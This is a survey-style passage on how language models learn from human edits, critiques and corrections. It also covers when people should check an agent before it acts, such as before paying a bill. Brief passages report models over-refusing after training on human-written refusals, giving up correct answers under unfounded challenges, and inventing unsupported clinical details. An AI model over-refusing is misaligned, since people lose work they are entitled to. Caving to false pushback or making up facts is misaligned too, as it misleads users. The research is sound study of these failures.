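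Adding the two formulas together gave by far the best summaries but hardly helped with emails from a weak user. The method in the last row adapts during the second phase. For each request, it picks the trained model with the lowest average cost so far, with an allowance for models it has rarely tried. Misra and colleagues recommend this method because it had the smallest worst-case shortfall compared with the best method, though that shortfall was only negligibly smaller than the combined formula's (0.159 against 0.161). Both results come from simulated users, and the researchers leave a study with people for future work.

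Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, also found that the signals work better together, this time with real edits by translators. They argue that an edit shows a preference more reliably than a comparison does. An annotator who compares two plausible translations may have to weigh fluency against accuracy, while an editor writes the new version to improve on the old one.

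They fine-tuned a language model on 7,000 edited translations into German and 9,290 into Russian. The model was initially poor at Russian and often translated its instructions instead of the text. It scored 65.1 out of 100 on an automatic quality metric. Training on preference pairs alone raised the score to 72.9, and imitation alone raised it to 93.6. Imitation followed by a mixture of the two reached 94.8, slightly above the translators' own edits, which scored 93.8. In German, where the model was already competent, preference pairs alone did about as well as imitation.

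This difference arises because preference training mainly reorders texts the model might already write. If the model assigns very low probability to both the draft and the edit, it can learn to rank them correctly and still write neither. Training the model to imitate the edit beforehand makes the edited version something it might plausibly write.

### Why a small edit can teach more than a fresh text

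Fine-tuning changes a model most where it gave the right word a low probability. In the edited hotel bill, the model already gives a high probability to nearly every word except the 5%, so the training concentrates there. A bill written from scratch would spread the training over layout and phrasing as well.

Training a model towards text it is unlikely to produce can also do harm. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways of using preference pairs to train a model to refuse unsafe requests. When the preferred answers were refusals written by people, which the model was unlikely to produce, it began to refuse too often and lost abilities it had learned earlier. Neither happened when the model wrote the refusals itself. An edited draft is partly the model's writing and partly a person's, so this result supports edits only indirectly.

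Both advantages disappear if the edit changes everything, for example when the reviewer replaces all five steps of the bill with a single sentence. In a preference pair, the two versions then have no shared opening text to cancel out. Used as a training target, the sentence works like a demonstration. The edit distance is close to its maximum, even though the draft had only one mistake. A description might still capture the lesson, since a language model could work out the 5% from the amounts in the new sentence.

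Misra and colleagues' results fit this account. On summaries, the strong user changed about as many words as the untrained model's output contained, and imitation worked better than preference pairs. Emails needed about half as many changes relative to their length, and preference pairs worked better. Preference pairs also worked better on summaries when the edits came from the weak user, who changes less. But the weak user's edits are incomplete as well as smaller, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

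An edited text is also close only to the draft it started from. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Amazon, where translators had corrected the output of older translation systems. A corrected translation keeps much of the old system's wording, so a newer model's unaided translation may be better overall. The old edits still provide useful information, such as the company's preference for conversational Hindi over formal vocabulary.

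The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 24,000 of these Hindi edits and measured the share of its translations that passed seven quality checks by another language model. Imitation raised the share by 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4, which is within the noise. Their method raised it by 14.9 points. The method makes both the old draft and its correction less probable, but lowers the draft's probability more. It also penalises the model if its own original translation becomes less probable, and limits how far the probabilities can shift at each token. Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found a similar gain of 13.8 points, although accuracy fell slightly.

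The same thing could happen with the hotel bill. Suppose an old system wrote bills without showing the steps, and a reviewer corrected the tax in one of them. A newer system that imitated the corrected bill would learn the right tax rate but might also stop showing its steps.

### Correct edits that teach the wrong lesson

A more serious problem is that reviewers know things the system doesn't. If the guests attached the hotel contract to their request, the correction is a *grounded edit*, because the system could have found the 5% itself. Without the contract, the same correction is still right, but it is an *ungrounded edit*, because the system couldn't have worked it out from the request.

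Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined how common this is in medicine. They had access to 30,000 de-identified patient visits across more than 50 specialties in the United States between 2023 and 2026. The visits came from a commercial product that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which a clinician then edits. The researchers estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one ungrounded edit, which a clinician might make because they had seen a new lab result or spoken to the patient after the recording ended.

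That figure is rough. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked a random 20 and judged the model right in 80% of cases. Multiplying the two percentages gives 45.6%. Because only 20 were checked, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to a half, and it would be higher if the model missed any ungrounded edits. Even at a third, ungrounded edits would be common in the data.

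Jeong and colleagues sort edits by three questions:

- *Is it clinical?* A clinical edit corrects a fact, adds something missing, removes something unnecessary, makes a statement more specific, or changes how certain it sounds. Other edits affect only format or style.
- *Is it grounded?* This applies to clinical edits and depends on whether the material given to the model supports the change.
- *Is it global or personal?* Most clinicians would make a global edit, while a personal one reflects the habits of an individual or a group.

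The real edits are confidential, so the researchers built a public substitute from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. Three small language models read the notes from a patient's hospital stay and drafted the part of the discharge summary that describes the stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written, first in content and then in style. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and judged each to be a change that a practitioner might reasonably make.

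The researchers fine-tuned each small model to imitate the edited versions of its own drafts. They also made filtered versions, in which GPT-5.5 labelled every edit and reversed the ungrounded ones before training. For one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, they varied how many ungrounded edits were reversed. The first column of results shows how much of the clinician's supported content the new summaries covered, and the second shows how many of the summaries' claims were supported by the patient's notes.

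| Training for Qwen-2.5-7B | Clinician's content covered | Claims supported by the notes | Accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 90.0% | 3.4 |
| All edits | 33.1% | 75.3% | 1.9 |
| Half of the ungrounded edits reversed | 34.0% | 81.1% | 2.4 |
| All ungrounded edits reversed | 32.5% | 88.0% | 3.3 |

Training on the raw edits nearly doubled coverage, but a quarter of the claims now had no support in the notes. Reversing the ungrounded edits removed most of this damage and barely reduced coverage. The summaries became better supported as the researchers reversed more of these edits, so even an imperfect filter helps. This matters because GPT-5.5's groundedness judgments matched clinicians' only 75% to 80% of the time. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the filter, 83.5% of the claims had support.

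The same pattern held for the other two models. Nurse practitioners also compared the trained models' summaries for ten patients with those from the untrained models. Summaries produced after training on raw edits were less well supported in eight cases. Those produced after training on filtered edits were less well supported in one case, equally well supported in six and better supported in three.

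Real edits may do less damage. GPT-5.5 copied so much from the clinicians' summaries that Qwen's drafts grew from an average of 107 words to 305, and a busy clinician would probably add less. Some details may also look unsupported only because the database lacks the relevant note. But the problem isn't limited to edits, because all three models also produced more unsupported claims when the researchers trained them on summaries that clinicians had written themselves.

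This happens on the hotel bill because training on the edit doesn't give the system access to contracts. If reviewers correct the tax to 5% on one bill, 7% on the next and 10% on another, but the requests never include the contracts, the system can't learn which rate applies. It can learn only that a finished bill states a definite rate, so it will invent one. The best response would have been to ask for the rate, but a reviewer who already knows it has no reason to replace the bill with a question.

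So training on a correct edit can teach the system the wrong thing. Using the edit as a preference pair doesn't solve this, because the request still contains no reason to prefer 5%. But the edit may be useful as a stored description, since "This hotel charges 5%" is the information the system needs if the same guests come back next year.

### Edits that express one person's taste

Some clinicians want bullet points and others want full sentences, and a model that imitates both learns a mixture that may suit neither. Jeong and colleagues tried removing such personal edits before training a shared model, in addition to filtering out ungrounded edits, with mixed results. For Qwen and Llama, the summaries became slightly better supported but covered less of what clinicians had written. The nurse practitioners rated five of the ten summaries as better supported than the untrained model's and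 four as worse.

One reason may be that taste is hard to identify. GPT-5.5's labels of edits as global or personal matched the experts' in only 13 of 25 cases, and the experts were unanimous in just 16. An edit that shortens a long list of normal test results, for example, could be one person's habit or an improvement most colleagues would welcome.

One person's preferences vary with the kind of document, so an assistant that has learned to write for children will do badly on a film review. When Gao and colleagues had the assistant keep a single description of the user for all documents, the edits to summaries totaled about 57,900 tokens, compared with 48,300 when it learned nothing. CIPHER avoids this problem by looking up what the user wanted for similar documents in the past.

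A preference can also be a rule that an organisation has chosen. Dhaipule and colleagues trained only on the Hindi edits that modernised the style or punctuation, to follow the company's style guide. In Turkish, where they kept every edit, their method gained only 4.6 points. The Turkish data were also less than half as large, so the smaller gain is weak evidence that filtering helps, but a written guide at least gives developers a standard for deciding which preferences the model should learn.

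### What an unedited passage shows

Editors leave many drafts unchanged. In the translations that Berger and colleagues used, this was true of 56.7% of the Russian drafts but only 6.4% of the German ones. The Russian drafts came from Microsoft's system and concerned its office software, while the German ones were translations of Wikipedia articles. The gap could reflect better drafts, easier sentences or less demanding editors, but the data don't show which.

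An unchanged draft has a different effect under each of the four uses of an edit. Under imitation, it becomes a target like any other, so the model trains on its own output as if a person had written it. As a preference pair, it is useless because the two versions are identical and give training nothing to change. As a cost, it gets a perfect score. CIPHER treats it as evidence that the current description is right and keeps that description. Gao and colleagues had to build in this rule because a language model asked to explain why a user made no edits would conclude that the user had no preferences.

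How strongly an unedited passage suggests that the text is correct depends on how likely it is that someone read it. Suppose one hotel bill in ten has the wrong tax rate, and every reviewer who reads that line corrects the error. If half of the reviewers read it, the rate on an unedited bill is still wrong 5.3% of the time. If only one in ten reads it, the figure is 9.1%, so the lack of an edit is almost no evidence that the rate is right.

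People who do read a passage may also leave a fault because fixing it isn't worth the trouble. For example, few guests would rewrite a clumsy sentence in a bill if the total is right. The weak user in Misra and colleagues' experiments behaves this way. Imitation did badly with this user because it treats everything the user left alone as correct.

Paid editors may have the opposite habit of changing too much. The annotators in Kreutzer and colleagues' study changed nearly every sentence they were asked to correct. Gao and colleagues found that when they told GPT-4 to edit a draft, it always changed something, even if the draft already met the user's wishes. They solved this by first asking it whether the draft needed any changes. An unchanged passage is fairly good evidence of quality if the editor tends to change too much, but not if the editor is a hurried user.

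Nearby edits also help show whether a reviewer accepted a part they left unchanged. A reviewer who corrects the tax rate and also changes 1,484 to 1,412 in step 4 has worked through the subtraction of the deposit and probably accepted it.

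## Saying in words what is wrong

An edit rarely comes with a reason, so whoever learns from it has to guess why the reviewer made the change. A critique can give the reason, but some critiques, such as "The tax looks odd", don't.

### What a critique can contain

| Part | On the hotel bill |
|---|---|
| Location | "In step 3..." |
| Fault | "...the tax is too high" |
| Reason | "The contract says 5% tax" |
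| Rule | "Always take tax rates from the contract" |
| Remedy | "Use 5%, giving 1,512 euros" |

Most critiques contain only one or two of these parts, but the system can often infer the others. For example, "The contract says 5% tax" gives just the reason. Only step 3 mentions tax, so the system can find the location, work out that 10% is too high and calculate the 1,512 euros.

The reason and the rule also help with later cases. Suppose two of the guests return for seven nights, which makes 14 room-nights, or 1,764 euros with 5% tax. A system that has learned what the contract says can calculate this. If the reviewer had only replaced 1,584 with 1,512, the system would have learned a number that isn't in the new bill. The edited line would read "Adding 10% tax gives 1,512 euros", which could mean that the rate is really 5%, that the hotel taxes only half of the room-nights, or that the guests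 get a 72-euro discount.

A system can also apply a reason or a rule too widely, for example by charging 5% at every hotel. *RLVF* (2024) tested this with 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some contexts. Models trained on the feedback with existing methods often followed it where it was irrelevant. Training the model to follow the feedback where it applies and to keep its old behaviour elsewhere greatly reduced the problem. The model then followed relevant feedback only slightly less.

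Sometimes a reviewer can fix a passage but can't explain what was wrong with it. A native speaker changes "strong rain" to "heavy rain" because it sounds better, and a guest who remembers paying 1,512 euros last year may not know the tax rate. If a form requires a reason, that guest might guess that the hotel charged the tax twice. The guest's figure would be right, but a system that learned from the explanation would halve the tax at the next hotel that charges 10%. Such reviewers give better feedback when they edit without giving a reason.

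### Training on the revised answer

The oldest way to train a language model on critiques is to turn each critique into something like an edit. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues gave a model a critique of its answer and had it write several revisions. They picked the revision most similar to the critique and fine-tuned a model to produce it from the original request alone.

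The researchers wrote critiques of 100 summaries of Reddit posts. On 100 new posts, evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on the revised versions to those by the posts' own authors 51% of the time. For a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries, the figure was 44%. Of the models tested, only the largest, with 175 billion parameters, could use critiques. When asked to remove particular words from a sentence, the largest got it exactly right 38.5% of the time and the next largest less than 10%. Models with 8 billion parameters can now revise their work from a critique.

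*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) was a much larger follow-up with weaker results. Hired annotators critiqued 5,000 summaries, naming the most important shortcoming of each. The model trained on the revisions beat human summaries only 31.3% of the time, down from 51% in the earlier study. That drop exaggerates the difference, because the annotators had written the human summaries for the study and these were better than the earlier ones. But with 100 critiques, the trained model did worse than the model that had written the drafts, which contradicts the earlier result. The researchers suspect that the critiques they wrote themselves for the earlier study had more often described what the summary should include, and so came closer to supplying a remedy.

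Training on human-written summaries gave a win rate of 28.9%, slightly below the 31.3% from training on revisions. The human summaries were better, but the revisions were easier for the model to imitate. The researchers also trained a reward model on comparisons. Using it to choose the best of 64 summaries beat every fine-tuned model that wrote just one. Adding this selection to the model trained on revisions raised its win rate to 50.8%, so the two kinds of feedback seem to provide different information.

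Revising helps even without a critique. Evaluators preferred revisions to the first drafts 59.4% of the time when the model had only a general request to improve them, and 63.9% when it also had the critique. The critique helped more with fixing the shortcoming that the annotator had named. Revisions fixed it 30.8% of the time without the critique and 49.6% with it, or 57.4% when a model also picked the best of five revisions.

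This method loses some of the information in a critique. If the request doesn't include the hotel contract, the model trains on a bill with 5% tax but not on the sentence that explains the rate, just as with an ungrounded edit. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, later methods keep the critique in the training text so that the model can learn how a critique leads to a revision. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to produce each answer given the feedback that the answer received. The model learns what kind of bill gets the comment "wrong tax rate" and what kind gets praise, and developers can then ask it for the kind that gets praise.

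### Getting it right without the critique

Users want a good answer on the first attempt, before any critique. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, with a critique in between, mostly taught models to do better on the second. They propose two ways to improve first attempts.

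In *self distillation*, the model learns to give its revised answer at the first attempt. Let x be the request, y′ the revised answer and R its reward, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the model's weights to increase

(R(y′) − b) × log π(y′ | x)

where π(y′ | x) is the probability of the revised answer given the request without the critique, and b is the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts are right, a right revision counts +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Comparing the revisions only with one another would fail just when critiques work best. If every revision is right, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing. Scheurer and colleagues' approach resembles a version of this that learns only from good revisions and ignores bad ones. In Song and colleagues' tests, that version did worse.

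In *feedback modeling*, the model also learns to predict the critique from the request and its own answer. After writing the hotel bill, for example, it would learn to predict the comment "the tax rate doesn't match the contract." Every failed attempt then provides a whole paragraph to learn from. With verdicts alone, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about a thousand attempts to get a useful signal for adjusting its weights. However, learning to predict critiques doesn't directly teach the model to write a better bill. Song and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that it changes parts of the model that rare successes barely affect. They don't prove that these changes improve the model's answers, so the evidence that the method works comes from the experiments.

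They trained Llama 3.1 8B on critiques of up to 200 words from Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times as large. The table shows results on the first attempt, without a critique. Stories are scored from 1 to 10, and the other figures are the share of correct answers.

| Task | Untrained | Verdicts only | Two attempts with a critique between them | Self distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
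| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzles) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (mazes) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains are very large on puzzles and modest on maths. With verdicts alone, the model got stuck answering "infeasible" to every maze. When told in a critique that one particular move down was allowed, it found the path on its next attempt. Self distillation worked much less well when Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with the sentence "Your previous answer was incorrect" (or "correct").

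So the content of the critiques matters, but a much stronger model wrote them, and it could probably solve many of these problems itself. The main comparison doesn't include training on that model's own solutions, which might have worked just as well. None of the critiques in the experiment were written by people, and Song and colleagues expect that real feedback would need filtering because it can be noisy or subjective.

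Critique-GRPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains a model on its first answers and its revisions together. The model revises only when all of its first answers to a question are wrong, and training gives extra weight to words in the revisions that the model would have been unlikely to write. Of the questions that a model kept failing, it solved 55% with step-by-step critiques and 7% with a bare "incorrect", whether or not the right answer was added. A model told that the share should be 470.67 euros still has to find the mistake in its calculation.

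The differences after training were smaller. On eight sets of maths, science and general questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.7% with the best method that used only verdicts. Critique-GRPO reached 44.6% with a bare "incorrect", 45.3% with the right answer added, and 47.1% with step-by-step critiques. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from a second try and a way to learn from it, without any explanation of the error. When the researchers introduced the parts of their method one at a time, critiques and revisions added 0.6 points, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unlikely words added 3.1. That weighting needs revisions to work on, so the 0.6 understates what critiques contribute, but how training uses them matters a great deal.

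### "Nope", "that's backward" and "it's the other way around"

Critiques also help improve the current answer, without any training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how detailed a critique needs to be for this. They started with answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, maths and logic. Gemini 3 Flash inserted an error into each answer by swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical step. It also wrote three replies from an imaginary user, meant to sound casual and slightly lazy. One explained the fix ("Other way around, X causes Y"), one named the problem ("That's backward"), and one only rejected the answer ("Nope").

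Two models then revised the faulty answers, and a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether they had repaired the planted error.

| User's reply | Repaired by Gemini 3 Flash | Repaired by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "You are wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The lower figures for Qwen given earlier come from the paper's text, which differs from its tables, but the gap is similar. Qwen gained most from the remedy, which repaired 15 points more errors than naming the problem did. For Gemini, the remedy added only 3 points, so a user with a strong model can usually just point out the problem. The two less detailed replies were tested on about 100 requests per type of error, so small differences between the rows are uncertain.

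When the planted error was a swapped cause and effect, Gemini repaired 84.8% of the answers without a reply, 79.6% after a bare rejection like "Makes no sense", and 91.1% after a reply that named the problem. A model told only that something is wrong may change the wrong thing, but the drop after a bare rejection amounts to about five answers and could be chance. For the other three types of error, a bare rejection raised the repair rate by about 6 points.

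In this comparison, the same model planted the errors and wrote the simulated users' replies, so these users always knew exactly what was wrong. Human annotators agreed that 92% of a sample of the altered answers were wrong, so the planted errors seem to have been genuine mistakes. The annotators also mostly agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro about which errors the revisions had repaired. The gains reported earlier for feedback from real conversations are much less reliable, because the judge there agreed only slightly with a human annotator (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Those results also don't separate the three levels of detail.

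Every rejection in the simulation was also deserved, but real users sometimes reject correct answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that on short factual questions, a challenge with no content led models to abandon correct answers and didn't help them fix wrong ones. This may differ from Don-Yehiya and colleagues' result because a model can find a reversed condition by rereading a long answer, but a challenge won't give it a date it doesn't know.

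### Critiques that are wrong

A detailed critique can do more damage than a bare rejection when the reviewer is mistaken. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) asked eight models multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a different one from another model. The original answer was right in about half of the cases. The models switched to the challenger's answer more often when the challenge included detailed reasoning, even if that answer was wrong. They also switched more often after a casual "The answer should be C", which gave no justification, than after a formally worded critique.

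A guest who writes "the tax is 7%, because the hotel is in the new tourist zone" might therefore persuade the system more easily than one who just writes "wrong". But the reason also gives the system something to check, and if it has the contract, it can look up the rate. Kim and Khashabi found that models were less likely to accept the same challenge when shown both answers side by side and asked to choose the better one. Making that comparison before changing anything could be another safeguard.

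How much a bad critique harms training depends on whether anything checks the revision. Song and colleagues reward a revision on maths or puzzles only if it gives the right answer, so a revision made wrong by a bad critique earns no reward. Zhang and colleagues' method also scores revisions separately, which may be why it worked even though only 60% of the step-by-step critiques they examined were valid. Scheurer and colleagues' method lacks this protection because it picks the revision that best follows the critique. Training on hotel bills without an answer key would also lack it.

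Models can also fail to follow a correct critique. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), a model with access to nearly complete correct answers wrote the feedback, but the models that received it still fell short of the accuracy they should have reached. The researchers attribute most of the remaining errors to resistance to the feedback rather than to poor feedback. They ruled out overconfidence as an explanation but didn't find the cause.

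More recent models still differ widely in how well they use feedback. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models feedback after each failed attempt. On one set of programming tasks, the best and worst of four models were 11 points apart after five independent attempts, but 52 points apart when they could see details of the failed tests between attempts. On a set of complex instructions, feedback narrowed the gap from 33 points to 7. A model that answers well on the first attempt therefore doesn't necessarily use critiques well. Revisions didn't always address the feedback, and some models repeated the same answer.

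### Revisions that change too much

A revision that addresses every point can still break something that was right before, as Yen and colleagues observed. After asking the system to change the tax, a reviewer has to read the whole bill again to check that nothing else, such as the deposit, has changed. This isn't necessary when the reviewer edits the tax directly.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) examined 530 repairs of nearly correct code in which five leading models fixed the error but changed far more than necessary. They rewrote how a function processed its data, added defensive checks, or changed what it returned. Such changes can be reasonable when someone asks for robust code, but here they mainly gave reviewers more to read. Telling the models to preserve the original code helped limit these edits.

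A critique that includes the location of the error makes unwanted changes easier to catch. If the reviewer names step 3, a program can flag any change that isn't in step 3 or the amounts that depend on it. With long answers, people may miss such changes on their own. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' annotators reported that they couldn't rule out new errors in the revisions.

### What people add when models can write critiques

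Model-written critiques are much cheaper than human ones, and they seem good enough for problems with checkable answers. When Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B criticise its own answers during training, it averaged 68.1% on the eight sets of questions. It averaged 68.3% with critiques from another model and 64.5% with the best method that used only verdicts. If a model benefits almost as much from its own critiques as from another model's, there is little reason to pay people to explain errors in maths.

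People can add facts and wishes that the model doesn't have, such as the terms of a contract it hasn't seen. They may also notice errors that models overlook. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases where Gemini 3 Flash had needed the user's explanation to repair a planted error, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose between the repaired answer and one that was still wrong. It chose the repaired answer only 54.6% of the time, partly because it favoured improvements in style. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers written by Qwen. It picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without help, but 72.2% of the time when it had needed the user's explanation.

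This suggests that models are worst at criticising the errors they can't fix, where a critique would help most. In such cases with feedback from real users, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the answer that had resolved the complaint only 34% of the time. That figure depends on the same unreliable judgments of what counts as resolved, and some of the rejected answers may have been worse in other ways. But a developer who keeps only the human critiques that a model judges to have improved an answer will probably throw away many of the most useful ones.

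## Correcting an agent while it works

Feedback on a finished answer can usually wait, but timing matters more for an agent that acts on its results. Suppose the hotel agent has a sixth step that charges 494.67 euros to each guest's card. If the reviewer corrects the tax after step 5, the agent has to redo three steps, but nobody has paid yet. If the correction comes after step 6, someone has to arrange three refunds of 24 euros, and other kinds of payment may be impossible to reverse.

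A correction during the run also changes every later step, which makes the record harder to learn from. Suppose the reviewer supplies the tax rate after step 3 and then gives the finished bill a thumbs up. Training on that thumbs up would make the mistaken 10% rate more likely too, because the approved run includes it. Developers therefore have to record where the reviewer stepped in and judge the agent's earlier steps separately.

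### How small errors add up

Long before language models became agents, researchers analysed how errors spread. In *imitation learning*, a system learns how to act from an expert's demonstrations, which contain only the situations the expert gets into. A good driver rarely leaves the lane, so recordings of good driving hardly ever show how to steer back into it. A learner that drifts towards the verge therefore has few examples to follow, so it makes more errors and drifts further.

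Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) give the classical analysis in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose a learner picks a wrong action with probability e at each step while it is in familiar situations, and each wrong step costs one unit. In the worst case it never recovers from its first error, so all the remaining steps are wrong too. In a run of T steps, an error in the first step costs T units, one in the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is therefore at most

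e × (T + (T − 1) + ... + 1) = e × T × (T + 1) / 2

which is of order e × T². If e is 0.01 and T is 100, this comes to 50.5. The sum counts some wrong steps more than once, and the exact figure for this worst case is about 37. An agent that gets 99% of familiar steps right could thus get more than a third of a 100-step task wrong.

Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects corrections in the situations that the learner actually reaches:

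1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into, including those that its errors lead to.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again on all of it, and repeat from 2.

The expected cost is then of order u × e × T, where e is the error rate in the learner's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the 100-step task contains about one wrong step instead of 37. If recovering from an error takes five steps, the cost is about five.

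This works only if the expert knows the right action even in unusual situations, the learner can imitate those actions with a low error rate, and there are enough rounds of correction. Errors also have to be recoverable. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, u is as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again. For example, corrections after a mistaken payment can teach an agent to request a refund, but that doesn't help if the bank won't return the money.

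### Why the worst case may not apply

Foster, Block and Misra argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that corrections have less of an advantage over demonstrations than researchers had assumed. The T² growth comes partly from assuming that e stays fixed as tasks get longer. But a 200-step demonstration contains twice as many examples as a 100-step one. If the learner applies the same rule at every step, e could fall by half, and then e × T² only doubles when T doubles. They prove that plain imitation can achieve this slower growth when the expert follows one fixed rule that the learner can represent. In that setting, corrections can't do better without further assumptions about the task.

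The worst case also assumes that the learner never recovers without help. Software agents often recover on their own, for example when a failed test leads them back to a bug. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts also exposes it to the consequences of its errors without human takeovers. The figure of 37 wrong steps therefore shows what can happen with a modern agent, but it isn't an estimate of what will.

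Takeovers have worked well in robotics, where errors are physical and practice is slow. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues had a person watch a robot arm practise tasks such as assembling parts and take control when it got into trouble. The robot learned from these takeovers and from automatic checks of its attempts. After 1 to 2.5 hours of practice per task, it succeeded almost every time, about twice as often as methods that only imitated people, and worked 1.8 times as fast as they did. The takeovers got the robot to situations where it could succeed, but it did better by practising from there than by copying the person.

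In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence combined demonstrations, takeovers and practice in a method called Recap. On some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso, Recap more than doubled the work the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failure rate. Those figures are for the whole combination, so they don't show how much the takeovers contributed.

### When to ask for a check

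An agent that stops after every step wastes the reviewer's time, while one that stops only at the end may have built a lot of work on an early error. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treated the choice of when to stop as a calculation. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as travel planning. The participants usually looked at the result and, if it was wrong, checked the steps in order until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

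Suppose the reviewer last checked the work after step i and will next check it after step j. The expected time from here to the end of the task is

c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [d × (m − i) + f + r × (j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. It takes c seconds to confirm a result, d to inspect one step, f to explain the fix, and r for the agent to redo one step. V is the shortest expected time from a given point onwards. A program works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest total.

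In the experiment, the agent took 20 seconds to redo a step in shopping tasks. If the hotel agent is equally slow and makes an error in step 3, a check after step 5 means redoing steps 3 to 5, which takes 60 seconds. A check after step 3 means redoing only that step, which saves 40 seconds but adds a confirmation. If the error is in step 5, the earlier check saves no redoing and only spares the reviewer from inspecting the first three steps again.

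Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the calculated checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Most of the time was saved because less work had to be redone, and 39 participants preferred the extra checks.

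The schedule would probably save less time in everyday use. Every run in this comparison contained an error, but at the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have none. In those runs, an extra check only takes time. The agents were also wrong at 7% to 12.5% of steps, and a more reliable agent needs fewer checks. Participants compared the schedule only with a single check at the end, so the experiment doesn't show that the schedule beats a simple rule, such as one check halfway through.

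Once an agent can pay bills, its mistakes can lose money as well as time. Suppose one hotel bill in a hundred is wrong, a wrong payment takes an hour to sort out, and a check takes 20 seconds. Checking just before payment then avoids an average of 36 seconds of repair work per bill, provided the reviewer notices the error. If only one bill in a thousand is wrong, it avoids 3.6 seconds and isn't worth the time. When nobody can reverse a payment, the money itself could be lost, so a check may be worthwhile even if errors are very rare. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be.

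### Four ways to step in

| Design | On the hotel bill | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or block each action | The agent asks before it charges the cards | Constant interruptions if it covers every action |
| Edit the plan beforehand | The reviewer changes "add 10% tax" to "add 5% tax" before the agent starts | A plan doesn't show how the agent will carry it out |
| Fork the run | The reviewer goes back to the end of step 2 and has the agent continue with 5% | The new run can't undo a payment |
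| Take over | The reviewer enters 1,512 euros and hands the bill back | The reviewer does part of the work |

Some tools let the user approve or block an agent's actions before they happen. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one called CowPilot, a browser extension that highlights each click or text entry before the agent makes it. The user can let the agent proceed, pause it or take over. Blocking an action prevents any harm it would have done, but the agent learns only that the user didn't want it. Frequent checks can also be a burden. One participant observed by Zhou and colleagues would rather have done the task personally than check every step, and people who get too many requests may start approving them out of habit. Asking for approval therefore suits the few actions that are hard to reverse.

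An error takes the least work to fix in the plan, before the agent has done anything. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that displays a plan as a diagram, with each step assigned to a specialised agent. Thirteen people from an industry research lab used it to repair faulty plans for questions such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average. A basic version let them comment on the whole plan or edit it by hand. A fuller version also let them comment on a selected part or have a language model merge or split steps.

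The extra options reduced mental effort but didn't improve the results. Participants reached the right answer 71% of the time with the basic version and 63.5% with the fuller one, a difference of about four answers out of 52, which could be chance. They typically combined methods, describing a large change in words, letting the model rewrite the plan, and then fixing the details by hand. Nobody named editing by hand as their favourite method, but people relied on it for exact changes because a rewrite by the model could break parts that were already right.

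A plan can also look right and still go wrong when the agent carries it out. For example, "Add the tax stated in the contract" is a good step, but the agent may misread the contract.

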